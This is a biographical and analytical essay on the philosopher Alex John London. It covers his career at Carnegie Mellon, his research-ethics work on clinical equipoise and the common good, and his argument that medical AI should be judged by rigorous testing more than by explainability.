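# Alex John London: research ethics and medical AI at Carnegie Mellon

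## Education, posts, honours and the move into AI

Alex John London is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh who works on the ethics of medical research and artificial intelligence. For most of the first two decades of his career, he wrote about clinical trials, especially how doctors can experiment on patients without sacrificing them for the benefit of future patients. He has also helped revise the international guidelines for research ethics. In AI ethics, he is best known for a 2019 paper on medical systems whose workings nobody can follow. He argued that doctors and regulators should judge such systems by careful testing, not by whether anyone can explain how they work.

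Research ethics is the study of what researchers, sponsors and overseers owe to the people in a study and to the public. In many countries a committee must approve a study on people before it begins. Americans call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB. Many of the studies that IRBs review are randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and then compare the groups. London explained why the comparison is needed in a 2026 podcast interview, Research Ethics Reimagined's *Scientific Research for the Common Good with Alex John London, PhD*. If someone takes a pill and their headache goes away, it might have gone away anyway, and researchers can only tell whether the pill helped by comparing with a group that didn't take it. The kind of AI that concerns London most is the machine-learning model, a program built from examples rather than hand-written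 rules. Developers feed a learning procedure many past cases, such as scans with their diagnoses, and the procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. The model can then make predictions about new cases, as long as they resemble the old ones.

### From Aristotle to clinical trials

London received an MA in 1996 and a PhD in 1999 from the University of Virginia, according to *Alex John London*, a profile from the University of Pittsburgh, where he also belongs to the bioethics institute. He went to Virginia to study ancient philosophy and ethics and, as he told Research Ethics Reimagined, knew nothing about research ethics. While he was a student, the department hired the bioethicist John Arras and offered London a job as his research assistant. London declined because he wanted to do "real philosophy", but accepted when he learned that the job would add a thousand dollars to his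 stipend. Arras's classes persuaded him that bioethics was real philosophy. Arras also thought that research ethics was full of deep problems and could not see why so few people worked on them. London, Arras and Bonnie Steinbock later co-edited the 2012 edition of *Ethical Issues in Modern Medicine*, a widely used textbook.

London's early papers cover philosophical ethics and international medical research. He published an article on Hobbes and the moral virtues in 1998, one on what Aristotle's *Rhetoric* offers practical ethics in 2000, and two in 2001, on how people acquire virtue in Aristotle's two ethical treatises and on the method of practical ethics. His other papers from 2000 and 2001 discuss medical trials that rich countries run in poor ones and the standard of care researchers owe participants there. London says this was the first topic in research ethics he took up. In his words,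 moving studies abroad at that time meant "externalizing risk to internalize benefits", with people in the host country bearing the dangers and people elsewhere getting the treatments.

He joined CMU's philosophy department in 2000. Much of the work at CMU uses decision theory and game theory, the mathematics of choice by one person or by several, and London soon began using them too. He wrote on sham surgery (placebo operations) with the statistician Joseph Kadane in 2002 and 2003. From 2010 he wrote with the philosopher Kevin Zollman, first on bargaining over the benefits of international research and then on Kant's idea of dignity.

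His most frequent co-author is Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University. The selected bibliography in *Alex John London*, a 2026 biography from Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department, lists fourteen papers they wrote together from 2008 to 2023, some with other authors. Many concern clinical translation, the process of turning laboratory findings into treatments and knowledge of how to use them. London's book *For the Common Good*, which the department dates to 2021 and others to 2022, grew out of this body of articles. He told the podcast's hosts that the papers had seemed to be on separate topics but came from one set of worries about the field, and that he wanted to bring those worries into the open.

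### Chairs and posts at Carnegie Mellon

London has held two named chairs. The first honours Clara L. West, dean and first professor of ethics at the Margaret Morrison Carnegie School for Women, which later became part of CMU. The appointment took effect on 1 July 2017, as Rea (2017) reported for the university in *Alex John London Receives Clara L. West Professorship in Ethics and Philosophy*. A Carnegie Mellon University notice from November 2023 gives the year as 2016, but Rea's date is better because Rea wrote in the week of the appointment and gave the exact day.

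London's second chair was funded by the law firm K&L Gates, which gave CMU $10 million in 2016, most of it for research and teaching on the ethics of AI and other computing technologies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), the money endowed one chair for a senior professor and one for a junior, three doctoral fellowships, an international conference every two years, an undergraduate scholarship fund and a yearly prize for a graduating student. On 1 November 2023 the university held a ceremony for its new chairholders, with London as K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies and Hoda Heidari in the junior post. Heidari is a computer scientist who studies fairness and accountability in machine learning that seriously affects people's lives. As of late 2026, the two led the K&L Gates Initiative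 in Ethics and Computational Technologies, according to its home page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies*.

London works on ethics at AI-CARING, a research institute whose profile of him, *Alex John London*, still gives his older title, Clara L. West Professor. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, correctly lists the West chair as a former post and the K&L Gates chair as his current one in its entry, *Alex John London*.

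The exact dates of two other positions are unclear. By 2017 London was director of CMU's Center for Ethics and Policy. The Center is in the philosophy department but also has members from the University of Pittsburgh, Duquesne University and the hospital group UPMC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *About Our Faculty*. By 2023 he was also chief ethicist at the Block Center for Technology and Society, another CMU centre. The department's 2026 biography mentions neither post.

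That silence is weak evidence about the directorship. The podcast's hosts introduced London as the Center's director in 2026, and PRIM&R's *Discussion Guide and Transcript* has the same wording. PRIM&R (Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research) is the association of research-ethics professionals that produces the podcast. London sits on its board, so its staff had good reason to get his title right. The Center still existed in July 2026, when Carnegie Mellon University's *Danielle Wenner* listed Wenner, a philosopher there, as its associate director. CMU's pages about London are weaker evidence because some are clearly old. The Center's profile of its director, Carnegie Mellon University's *Alex John London*, was online in June 2025 but described a 2023 conference in the present tense.

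London's time as chief ethicist has probably ended. Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees* still listed the post in March 2026, but the page may be out of date, since its newest doctoral fellows are from 2024–2025. In 2026, PRIM&R wrote that London "has also served" in the post. In November 2026, the Block Center's own staff list, Carnegie Mellon University's *Our People*, included London among the advisers and affiliates and mentioned only the professorship.

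### Honours and advisory work

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities gave London its Distinguished Service Award in 2007. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State, elected him a fellow in 2011, and he served on its fellows' council from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 he won the Elliott Dunlap Smith Award, the top teaching prize of CMU's college of humanities and social sciences. He has also held a New Directions Fellowship, through which the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation pays humanities scholars to train in a second field; CMU gives no year for it.

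London's first advisory posts were in research ethics. From 2007 to 2018 he belonged to the ethics working group of the HIV Prevention Trials Network, an American-funded organisation that runs HIV studies in many countries, and helped to draft its guidance. He commented as an expert at three meetings on the 2013 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people. From 2012 to 2016 he was in the working group that revised the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which many countries without detailed rules of their own rely on. In 2016 and 2017 he served on the US National Academies' committee on the clinical trials of the 2014–15 Ebola outbreak. The committee had to consider whether researchers should randomise patients during a deadly epidemic, a question on which London had strong views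 and had published widely.

London served in the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics and governance of AI from 2019 to 2025. The group published guidance on AI for health in 2021 and on large multi-modal models (systems that handle text, images and other kinds of data) in 2024. From 2020 to 2025 he was also on the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on biological research that could be misused to cause harm. He had written about biochemical weapons and research ethics as early as 2003. In April 2025 he co-chaired the planning of a National Academies workshop on a newer concern about misuse, whether scientists should publish computer models of dangerous organisms. He also served on a National Academy of Medicine committee that published a framework for fair innovation in health in 2023, and he now belongs to a WHO working group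 on adaptive platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop treatments as they proceed.

The posts are good evidence that governments and international bodies wanted London's advice. But committees of this kind write by consensus, so the posts don't show which sentences in a report are his or which he argued against.

### The move into AI

London sees his work on AI as a continuation of his work on clinical trials. When people ask whether the two subjects are far apart, he told Research Ethics Reimagined, he replies that "they're just two phases of the same thing". In both, nobody yet knows whether something works, and somebody has to produce the evidence. He linked this idea to Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate and founder of AI research who taught at CMU. London met Simon as a very young assistant professor, which must have been in his first months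 there, since Simon died in February 2001. Simon held that people can understand a simple program by reading it line by line, but that past a certain complexity they can only learn about it from the outside, as they would about an alien. London concludes that such a system needs to be treated like a drug, because doctors can establish what a drug does without knowing why it does it.

That recollection dates from 25 years later, and the publications start more slowly. The earliest item CMU lists under "Ethics and AI" is a 2006 paper with Ashok Bharucha and four others on the ethics of research that uses electronic surveillance, which could equally be listed under research ethics. The next is from 2015, when London and Frauke Hoss tried using graphical models, diagrams of how one variable depends on another, to test whether a social system is morally coherent.

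London began publishing regularly on AI in 2017 with David Danks, who then held a chair in philosophy and psychology and was head of London's department. That year they published one paper on algorithmic bias, at a major AI conference, and one on the regulation of autonomous systems. In the second, as Rea reported that summer, they called for driverless-car rules modelled on the way governments approve drugs. London was therefore comparing AI with drugs in almost the first thing he wrote on AI regulation, which supports his account of one continuous interest. He and Danks published a further paper, on autonomous vehicles, in 2018.

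The K&L Gates money had already paid for a conference at CMU on 9 and 10 April 2018, the first in the series. Its topics included trust between people and machines and the regulation of new technology (Simmons and Mattera, 2018, *Experts Discuss Ethical, Social and Policy Issues of Artificial Intelligence*). London received his chair five years later, in recognition of the move into AI he had already made.

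London then turned to medicine, publishing "Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence" in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2018 and the paper on black-box decisions there in 2019. He also lectured to people who might act on the argument. In October 2018 he spoke at an industry summit on US Food and Drug Administration inspections, in a talk whose title described medical deep-learning systems as "More Like Drugs Than You Might Think". In October 2019 he presented on explainability to the WHO expert group, which he had joined that year. Outside medicine, he judged the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition for AI projects, from 2017 to 2019, and was a programme co-chair of the 2023 conference on AI, ethics and society, which the two main American computing associations in the field run jointly.

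Since October 2021 London has also co-led the ethics core of the AI Institute for Collaborative Assistance and Responsive Interaction for Networked Groups (AI-CARING), which the US National Science Foundation set up with a grant of almost $20 million. The computer scientist Sonia Chernova leads the institute, and the University of Pittsburgh lists the award as ending in September 2026. London's papers on assistive AI from these years include one from 2023 on smart assistants that keep older adults company and support them, and one from 2026, with Mai Lee Chang and others, on what should happen when an older person who has come to rely on an assistive system can no longer use it. In 2024 he and Heidari published a paper on what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone.

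His public manner has become more combative as expectations of AI have risen. At a Seattle University conference in 2024, he told the audience that "it's my job to go and say uncomfortable things to people", and added that philosophers have been put to death for it (Seattle University, *Tech ethicist on why healthcare isn’t ready for ambitious AI overhaul*, 2024). But in the 2026 interview he called himself "a certain kind of nerd" who enjoys playing with these systems. He said he feels a little robbed, because claims about them are so inflated that he spends most of his time lowering people's expectations.

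The K&L Gates Initiative devoted its conference of 5 November 2026 to the same complaint. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, said that AI could automate routine work and advance precision medicine, but that enthusiasm had inflated expectations and put the quality of research in doubt. John Halamka, president of the Mayo Clinic's digital health platform, was to give the keynote. The first session was on why AI for health care is so hard to develop, with Hana El-Samad of the biotechnology company Altos Labs and Mark Sendak, whose company helps hospitals choose AI products and check that they work.

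## Research ethics: equipoise, reasonable risk and the common good

A doctor who enrols a patient in a randomised trial leaves the choice of treatment to chance. If the doctor already thinks one treatment is better, some patients will get care the doctor considers second-best. London accepts most of the solution the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987 but rejects Freedman's reason for it. His own reason led him to a theory of what medical research is for.

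### Whose uncertainty counts

The word "equipoise" entered research ethics in 1974, when the legal scholar Charles Fried used it for a doctor's genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. On this view, a doctor may offer a trial only while undecided. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that hardly any trial could meet that standard. He called the state it required "theoretical equipoise", in which the evidence for two treatments balances exactly, and pointed out that a hunch or one early result can upset it. Each pair of patients adds as much to the final statistics as any other, so a doctor who feels uneasy about enrolling the last pair, when the results have almost settled the question, should have felt uneasy after the first. Freedman also cited a breast cancer trial that closed because too few patients joined, which its investigators blamed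 largely on their own lack of equipoise.

Freedman's alternative was clinical equipoise, which exists when the community of expert clinicians has no consensus about which treatment is better. He held that an ethical trial must begin in clinical equipoise and be designed so that it is reasonable to expect a successful trial to settle the dispute. An individual doctor may firmly prefer treatment B and still enrol patients, as long as she recognises that colleagues she considers responsible and competent prefer A. Freedman thought this held even if the investigators would want B for their own families. Clinical equipoise ends when no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour A.

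He defended the change by arguing that good medicine is a shared achievement. Doctors are licensed after they show that they have learned what the profession knows, "not after they reveal a superior capacity for guessing".

### The integrative approach

London thinks this defence leaves a gap, because Freedman's followers still based equipoise on the doctor's duty to the patient. London (2007) argued in *Two Dogmas of Research Ethics and the Integrative Approach to Human-Subjects Research* that this duty, as most people understand it, binds one doctor to one patient. The doctor must recommend what she herself judges best, whatever her colleagues think. Critics of equipoise had already made this point, and two defenders of equipoise, Paul Miller and Charles Weijer, partly conceded it in 2003. They proposed that the community's uncertainty should decide whether a trial may start, and that the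 individual doctor's uncertainty should decide whether a particular patient may join.

London objects that this veto is paternalistic. He imagines a patient who sees two specialists. One recommends the first treatment and warns against the second, and the other advises the opposite. The patient reads up on the disease, learns that the two belong to rival schools, and finds no reason to trust one over the other. Neither specialist is uncertain, so neither could offer him a trial. He would have to pick a specialist at random, which is also a gamble but produces no evidence about the treatments.

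In papers from 2006 and 2007, London replaced the doctor's duty with a claim about what people owe one another as equals, and called the result the integrative approach. It depends on a distinction between personal and basic interests. Personal interests come from someone's own plans and tastes, such as a love of mountain climbing. Everyone shares the same basic interests in being able to think, decide, feel and form relationships, and so to make and follow a life plan. Researchers may ask volunteers to risk personal interests for other people's sake, for example by giving up time or putting up with pain, but they may not treat the volunteers' basic interests as less important than anyone else's.

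Under London's definition, a study's risks are reasonable if the study intrudes on participants no more than sound science requires and if its risks are consistent with equal regard for the basic interests of participants and of the people the research is meant to serve. He then gives separate tests for the treatments in a trial and for procedures that serve only the research.

Serious illness threatens basic interests, so the treatment test requires that sick participants get at least competent medical care. In London's version, a trial passes if every treatment it might assign to a patient is admissible for that patient. A treatment is admissible if experts are uncertain or divided about whether some other option is clearly better for the patient.

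Suppose a trial compares treatments A and B, and 100 informed specialists say which they would recommend for a typical patient.

| Stage | Specialists' recommendations | Admissible treatments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 60 for A, 40 for B | A and B | The trial may begin |
| Early results lean towards B | 30 for A, 70 for B | A and B | The trial may continue |
| Strong evidence for B | 100 for B | B only | Researchers must stop assigning A |

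At the second stage, 30 specialists have changed their minds, but patients assigned to A still get care that a reasonable minority of experts would recommend. The test can also exclude a patient from a trial that is acceptable for others. If every specialist agrees that B would harm people with kidney disease, those patients cannot join, even at the start.

For the other test, which covers extra blood samples, scans and biopsies, London compares research with other activities that society allows. He argues that a fair comparison needs an activity in which danger is a necessary evil (unlike in motor racing), the public oversees the risks, other people get most of the benefit, and participants entrust themselves to an expert. Volunteer firefighting has only the first three features, so he doubts that research should be allowed to be as dangerous as the most dangerous firefighting work. He offers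 no numerical limit and calls the question an open problem.

### The objection that research is not treatment

The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody are the best-known critics of equipoise. In *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003), they argued that the ethics of research differs fundamentally from the ethics of treatment and that the field should abandon clinical equipoise. They developed this argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007).

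One of their examples is a six-week trial of a new antidepressant against a placebo. Although nobody knows whether the new drug beats the placebo, clinical equipoise rules the trial out, because effective antidepressants exist and the placebo group would go without them. Comparing the new drug only with an old one may not show whether it works. Depression comes and goes, and many patients improve on placebos, so if the two drugs do equally well, both may have worked, or neither.

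Miller and Brody then imagine a study of the biology of depression that, like the placebo trial, leaves patients untreated for six weeks. Component analysis, the leading method built on equipoise, judges treatments and research procedures by different standards. Reviewers might therefore reject the placebo trial and approve the biology study, although the patients run the same risk. Miller and Brody also find it odd to claim that a trial preserves a doctor's duty of care. In their words, a doctor is "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine" when the doctor picks a drug by tossing a coin and does not know which drug the patient is getting.

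They propose asking whether a study exploits its participants instead. The study must have social value and a sound design, and its risks must be reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge gained. Researchers must select participants fairly, get their consent, treat them with respect and submit to independent review.

London replied in 2007 in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Bioethics*, "Clinical Equipoise: Foundational Requirement or Fundamental Error?", and in *Two Dogmas*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Miller and Brody's article. He agrees that a doctor's duty to a patient is the wrong basis for equipoise. But he thinks Miller and Brody make the same mistake as their opponents by deriving the limits on research from somebody's professional role. If the limits come from participants' standing as equals, patients keep their claim to competent care when they enter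 a trial, whatever the researcher's job is. The coin-tossing objection is then much weaker, because London's test concerns which treatments a patient may receive, not whether a good doctor would randomise.

He also disputes Miller and Brody's description of research as having a utilitarian purpose. Utilitarianism, London notes, combines three ideas: that outcomes determine what is good, that only welfare counts in an outcome, and that the best outcome has the largest total welfare. Someone who says research serves the common good accepts at most the first. If reviewers are to trade participants' health for knowledge, they also need a way to measure the knowledge and weigh it against the harm. Miller and Brody answered that this is a matter of judgment. London thinks this answer leaves reviewers without guidance when their intuitions conflict.

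London has the stronger argument about foundations. His complaint about measurement is less convincing, because he has no precise rule for research-only procedures either. Nor does the integrative approach remove the drawback in the depression cases. It seems to hold both studies to the same standard, which removes the inconsistency. But if six weeks without treatment is below competent care, it forbids both, and Miller and Brody think some such research is worth doing. The approach may be more lenient about minor illness. Because its treatment test protects only basic interests, it could allow a placebo in a hay-fever trial, a result that Freedman and his colleagues resisted.

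The dispute was still going ten years later, in a 2017 debate in the *BMJ*. In *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, Hey, London and colleagues defended equipoise as the best available justification for enrolling patients, while Annette Rid and Franklin Miller repeated that research need not follow the norms of clinical practice. The defence began with patients' interest in competent care and doctors' duty to provide it. That is closer to the traditional view than London's solo papers are, perhaps because Weijer was a co-author.

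London has since refined the idea of expert disagreement. In *The Integrative Approach to Assessing and Managing Risk*, a chapter of his later book, he locates uncertainty in a "moderately idealized" community of diverse experts, which makes the standard more than a poll of current practitioners. In *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (2023), London, Kane and Kimmelman distinguish several patterns of disagreement. For instance, experts may split into two confident camps, or most of them may be mildly unsure, and a trial that would settle one situation might not settle the other.

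### Clinical translation and the work with Kimmelman

Equipoise is a standard for a single trial, but London also considered, with Jonathan Kimmelman, what a whole series of trials produces. In "The Structure of Clinical Translation" (2015), Kimmelman and London argued that the most important product is knowledge of how to use the drug, because the same chemical may cure, poison or do nothing, depending on the dose, the timing and the patient. They argued that this knowledge is missing from the common picture of drug development as a pipeline, in which promising molecules go in, drugs come out, and every molecule that drops out looks like waste. They called a drug together with the knowledge and practices that make it useful an "intervention ensemble".

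On this model, trials that fail in the ordinary sense can still be valuable. Imagine a cancer drug that works only at a high dose and only in patients with a certain mutation. To learn this, researchers have to try doses that turn out too low and treat patients who turn out not to benefit. A failure may also cast doubt on the theory behind a drug, and therefore on other drugs that rely on it. This is why the pair titled another 2015 paper "Why Clinical Translation Cannot Succeed Without Failing". But if a study is too small to give an answer, or nobody publishes the result, patients have taken risks for nothing.

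It also exposes a weakness in ethical review. A committee normally judges one protocol, but the value of a trial depends on which other trials are under way. Several companies might each propose a reasonable study of a similar drug for the same disease. Each study could pass review, although together they would expose more patients than necessary and leave other questions unstudied. In 2019 London and Kimmelman therefore argued that reviewers should assess whole portfolios of related trials. However, the trials in a portfolio often belong to competitors, and no ordinary ethics committee has authority over them all. Carnegie Mellon University describes the work on translation as concerned with incentives, particularly with getting those competing parties to produce reliable and relevant information.

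In "Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism", published in *Science* in April 2020, London and Kimmelman argued that an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic does not excuse weaker studies. Doctors needed to know which treatments worked, and poor evidence could lead them to use harmful or useless ones. Small overlapping trials also competed for the same patients. London and Kimmelman wanted sponsors and health authorities to coordinate on fewer, better trials. Equipoise supports their position because randomisation does not deprive patients of a proven treatment when nobody knows what works.

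In the preface to *For the Common Good* (2022), London praises Britain's RECOVERY trial as a model of how to learn during a crisis. The trial compared several treatments in patients across many hospitals. Within months it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives and that hydroxychloroquine, which some politicians had promoted, did not help hospitalized patients.

### The argument of *For the Common Good*

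The book begins with the fear that research will sacrifice individuals to society's needs. In 1967 the physician Walsh McDermott wrote that when those needs conflict with an individual's rights, "someone has to play God". Two years later the philosopher Hans Jonas tried to protect individuals by denying that research serves the common good in a way that creates a duty to do it. According to London, both men assumed such a duty would be strong enough to override participants' rights. Jonas's view largely prevailed, and research ethics came to treat research as an optional, private arrangement between researchers and volunteers. London wants to restore the duty to do research without letting it override participants' rights.

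London starts by defining the common good as the basic interests that people in a free society share. They want different lives, but each has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan. He distinguishes the common good in this sense from the good of society as a separate thing and from the sum of everyone's welfare.

His next premise is that a just society's institutions must advance those interests for everyone equally. They need knowledge to do that. Even a well-intentioned health service can waste money or hurt people if it does not know which treatments work, and often only research can show this. Research findings are also a public good in the economist's sense, because one hospital's use of a finding leaves it available to every other hospital, and researchers can hardly stop anyone from using it once they publish it.

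London concludes that communities have a "strong social imperative", which he calls the egalitarian research imperative, to support research that fills gaps in what their institutions can do for people's basic interests. It does not oblige anyone to join a trial, because the imperative is to support research as a voluntary scheme of cooperation. He also uses this account to answer McDermott. The interests that justify research give participants a claim to be treated as free and equal, so researchers who sacrificed participants would undermine the same interests that justify their work.

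London's argument is most open to dispute where it moves from the need for knowledge to a strong duty to produce it. Millions of people lack treatments that already work, and money for clinics might serve their basic interests better than money for trials. London limits the duty to research that addresses real gaps, but that limit is not enough to determine how a government should divide its budget. He acknowledges that defending every part of his view would take more than one book.

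### Oversight without paternalism

London thinks ethics committees should do more than protect participants from researchers. The usual defence of these committees is that participants cannot judge complicated risks and need such protection. But if protection is their only purpose, it is hard to explain why anyone should care which questions researchers study or what happens to the results.

He treats research as a problem of cooperation, and on that basis he defends reviewing studies before they begin. All researchers depend on the public's willingness to take part. A researcher who cuts corners keeps the gain, while everyone in the field shares the loss of trust, as in a tragedy of the commons. Like used-car buyers, volunteers also cannot easily tell a good study from a worthless one, so they may avoid both. Independent review gives them a reason to trust a study without investigating it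 themselves, even if they are able to look after their own interests.

London thinks joining a study is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, two models from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, as PRIM&R summarises it, everyone gains from cooperating as long as enough others do, so people mainly need assurance that others will cooperate. The comparison works best when participants, or people like them, can expect to benefit from a system of sound research. It is less persuasive for someone whose country runs the trials but will never be able to afford the treatment.

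The last part of the book concerns such countries. The "fair benefits" approach lets a host community and a foreign sponsor negotiate any package of benefits both accept. London and Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that this works like an auction in which poor communities bid against each other by asking for less. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer posed a harder challenge. He thought that even an exploitative study should be allowed if participants freely consent and benefit and nobody else is harmed, because rules that drive the sponsor away may leave desperate people with nothing.

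London replies that Wertheimer's conclusion follows only if research is a private deal. He argues that people already have claims on their own institutions, and that research in a poor country should help those institutions meet the country's health needs. This explains what is wrong with a trial that uses poor patients to develop a drug for rich ones. Wertheimer's worry remains, however, because a sponsor can still leave. London also recognises that it may be unfair to make a few sponsors and researchers responsible for wider injustice.

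### Reception

Reviewers have read the book as an attempt to rebuild the field around justice. Douglas MacKay's *Review of For the Common Good* presents the book's central idea as a view of research as cooperation between free and equal people, and stresses the book's conclusion that clinical and social research is not morally optional. MacKay knew the project well. He had commented on an early version of the chapter on the common good, and he co-edited the handbook that includes *Equipoise* (London 2020), which defends the link between social value and equal respect.

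Rid and Franklin Miller's objection, which they made in the 2017 debate before the book appeared, also applies to the book. They allow investigators to do things that are not in a participant's medical interest when valuable knowledge requires it. London allows this too, for biopsies and scans, but he will not let a seriously ill participant's treatment fall below competent care. The two sides therefore disagree most about placebo trials in which patients are ill enough for treatment to matter, but not so ill that a few weeks without it would do lasting damage.

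## Medical AI: why London puts testing ahead of explanation

Hospitals can now use software that reads scans or predicts which patients will get worse, but often nobody can say how it reached a particular answer. In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, London rejected the view of many writers on AI ethics that doctors should not rely on such a system until someone can explain its answers. His argument grew out of his work on drug trials. He wrote that medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work, and that doctors have harmed patients by trusting untested explanations.

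In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They describe London as the figurehead of those who put reliability first. They place the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the other side, as someone who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

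### From bridges to drugs

London's paper is mainly about deep learning, which is machine learning with models made of many layers of simple connected units. After training such a model, developers test it on new cases. They understand the training procedure, but the finished model may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A small change in an apparently irrelevant part of the data can alter which features count most.

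London grants that experts in some fields earn trust by explaining their decisions. Structural engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave before anyone builds it, and can tell the client which features are essential and which are negotiable. Outsiders can then judge the engineers' decisions and hold them responsible for avoidable mistakes. These explanations give reasons based on knowledge of causes, and they work for bridges because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter.

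Doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and when London wrote, nobody was sure why lithium steadies mood, though it had been in use for half a century. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, despite the theories behind them. Some theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Doctors' own judgment is often opaque too, since they cannot always say how they adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, or whether an equally good colleague would agree.

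London's next premise is that less accurate systems lead to deaths, because they miss disease or send healthy people for needless tests. Unless there is firm evidence of a compensating benefit, he wrote, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". He concludes that where doctors lack causal knowledge, a general rule that AI must be explainable is unfounded and may hurt patients. This conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it does not count against an explainable system that is as accurate as its rivals, or against requiring explanations for a particular use.

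Instead of causal knowledge, critics may ask only for interpretability, meaning that people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. London replies that it is unclear what this means. If it means that someone can give a plausible account of a decision afterwards, both doctors and deep-learning systems often meet the standard, but the account may have little to do with what produced the decision. If it means that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, deep-learning systems fail, but so do large versions of simple models and most human decisions. Neither definition covers the more modest aim of seeing whether a given feature raises or lowers a prediction, which matters in the best-known example in the debate.

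### The pneumonia model

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home might therefore deny asthmatics that care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

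London thinks the case shows the need for testing. The network correctly predicted who was most likely to die given the care patients were already getting, and a hospital could use those predictions to find patients who need more than standard care. It could not predict who would be in most danger without treatment, because the data recorded deaths after treatment and contained too little about the treatment itself. London points out that this problem affects many patients besides asthmatics. With fuller records, he says, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. Developers should therefore work out what their data allow a model to predict, check how accurately it does so, and use it only for that.

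He is right about the source of the error, but the case supports his critics more than he acknowledges. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have made the network look accurate, because asthmatics there did die less often. Researchers noticed the problem because a readable model they had trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers risk. A trial that used the network to decide admissions might also have exposed the error, but only after some asthmatics had gone home untreated. Looking inside a model can be an easy safety check before a trial, even if it cannot replace one.

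### What London asks for instead

London wants regulators to limit each AI system to specific tasks at which it has been shown to be accurate and reliable, much as they approve drugs for stated conditions. He wants testers to find out during development where the system performs poorly, and to use several data sets that reflect the variety of real patients and hospitals. Before routine use, a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, should compare the system with standard care on clinically important outcomes. If doctors do the same task, researchers should test them too. Hospitals should then keep auditing the system, because patients and practices change.

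London also means these rules to secure accountability and non-domination (freedom from arbitrary interference by those who hold power). In engineering, explanations serve both purposes by showing that an expert's decision is not a whim. In medicine, London relies on evidence and restricted uses instead. If a hospital may use a system only for tasks on which it has outperformed the alternatives, the hospital cannot easily use it to impose its own preferences, and outsiders can blame the hospital for using it on anything else.

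London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, explained why a good prediction may be a bad guide to action. Tobacco-stained fingers at age 50 may predict lung cancer by 60, but cleaning the fingers will not prevent it. A predictive model estimates P(t | m), the probability of outcome t among people in whom doctors observe m. To choose a treatment, doctors need P(t | do(m)), the probability of t if somebody intervenes to bring m about. London's real example is software that predicted the cost of patients' care, which many hospitals used to decide who should get extra services. Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs, so the hospitals gave them lower priority than equally sick white patients.

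In the same paper, London cited evidence that developers had seldom met his standard. In a study of 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, public documents suggested that all but four had been tested only retrospectively, on past data. He also cited a review of 65 randomised trials, in which two-fifths of the prediction tools that had performed well in earlier studies brought patients no benefit over routine care. These figures are for older tools, but they are good evidence that success on stored data does not guarantee success in a clinic.

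McCradden, Joshi, London and colleagues (2023) turned the standard into a checklist in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*. They borrowed the idea of an "intervention ensemble" from work on clinical translation and treated a model as one part of a larger system of people, knowledge and practices. Their main example was IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes.

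| What users need to know | What McCradden and colleagues found for IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| The use, and how it should help | It should get patients to specialists sooner; no study had measured referral speed or patients' eyesight |
| The exact task | It finds more than mild damage in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease; a trial at ten primary care sites tested this |
| The standard for success | The trial required it to detect over 75% of cases and clear over 77.5% of healthy patients; it achieved 87% and 90% |
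| Performance in different groups | Similar by race, ethnicity and sex |
| Conditions of use | A standard camera and staff with four hours' training |
| Monitoring after release | No published plan |

In 2019 London cited the IDx-DR trial when he called for trials with clinically meaningful results. The 2023 paper notes that the trial measured diagnostic accuracy and did not show whether patients were better off, so his standard had become stricter, or at least more explicit. McCradden and colleagues welcome interpretable systems but consider interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for responsible use.

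### From accurate findings to healthier patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accused London of assuming that accuracy leads to better health. An algorithm's finding helps patients only if a doctor acts on it, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice, especially if they have seen it make a mistake or cannot see how it works. Doctors might therefore do more good with a less accurate system that they understand.

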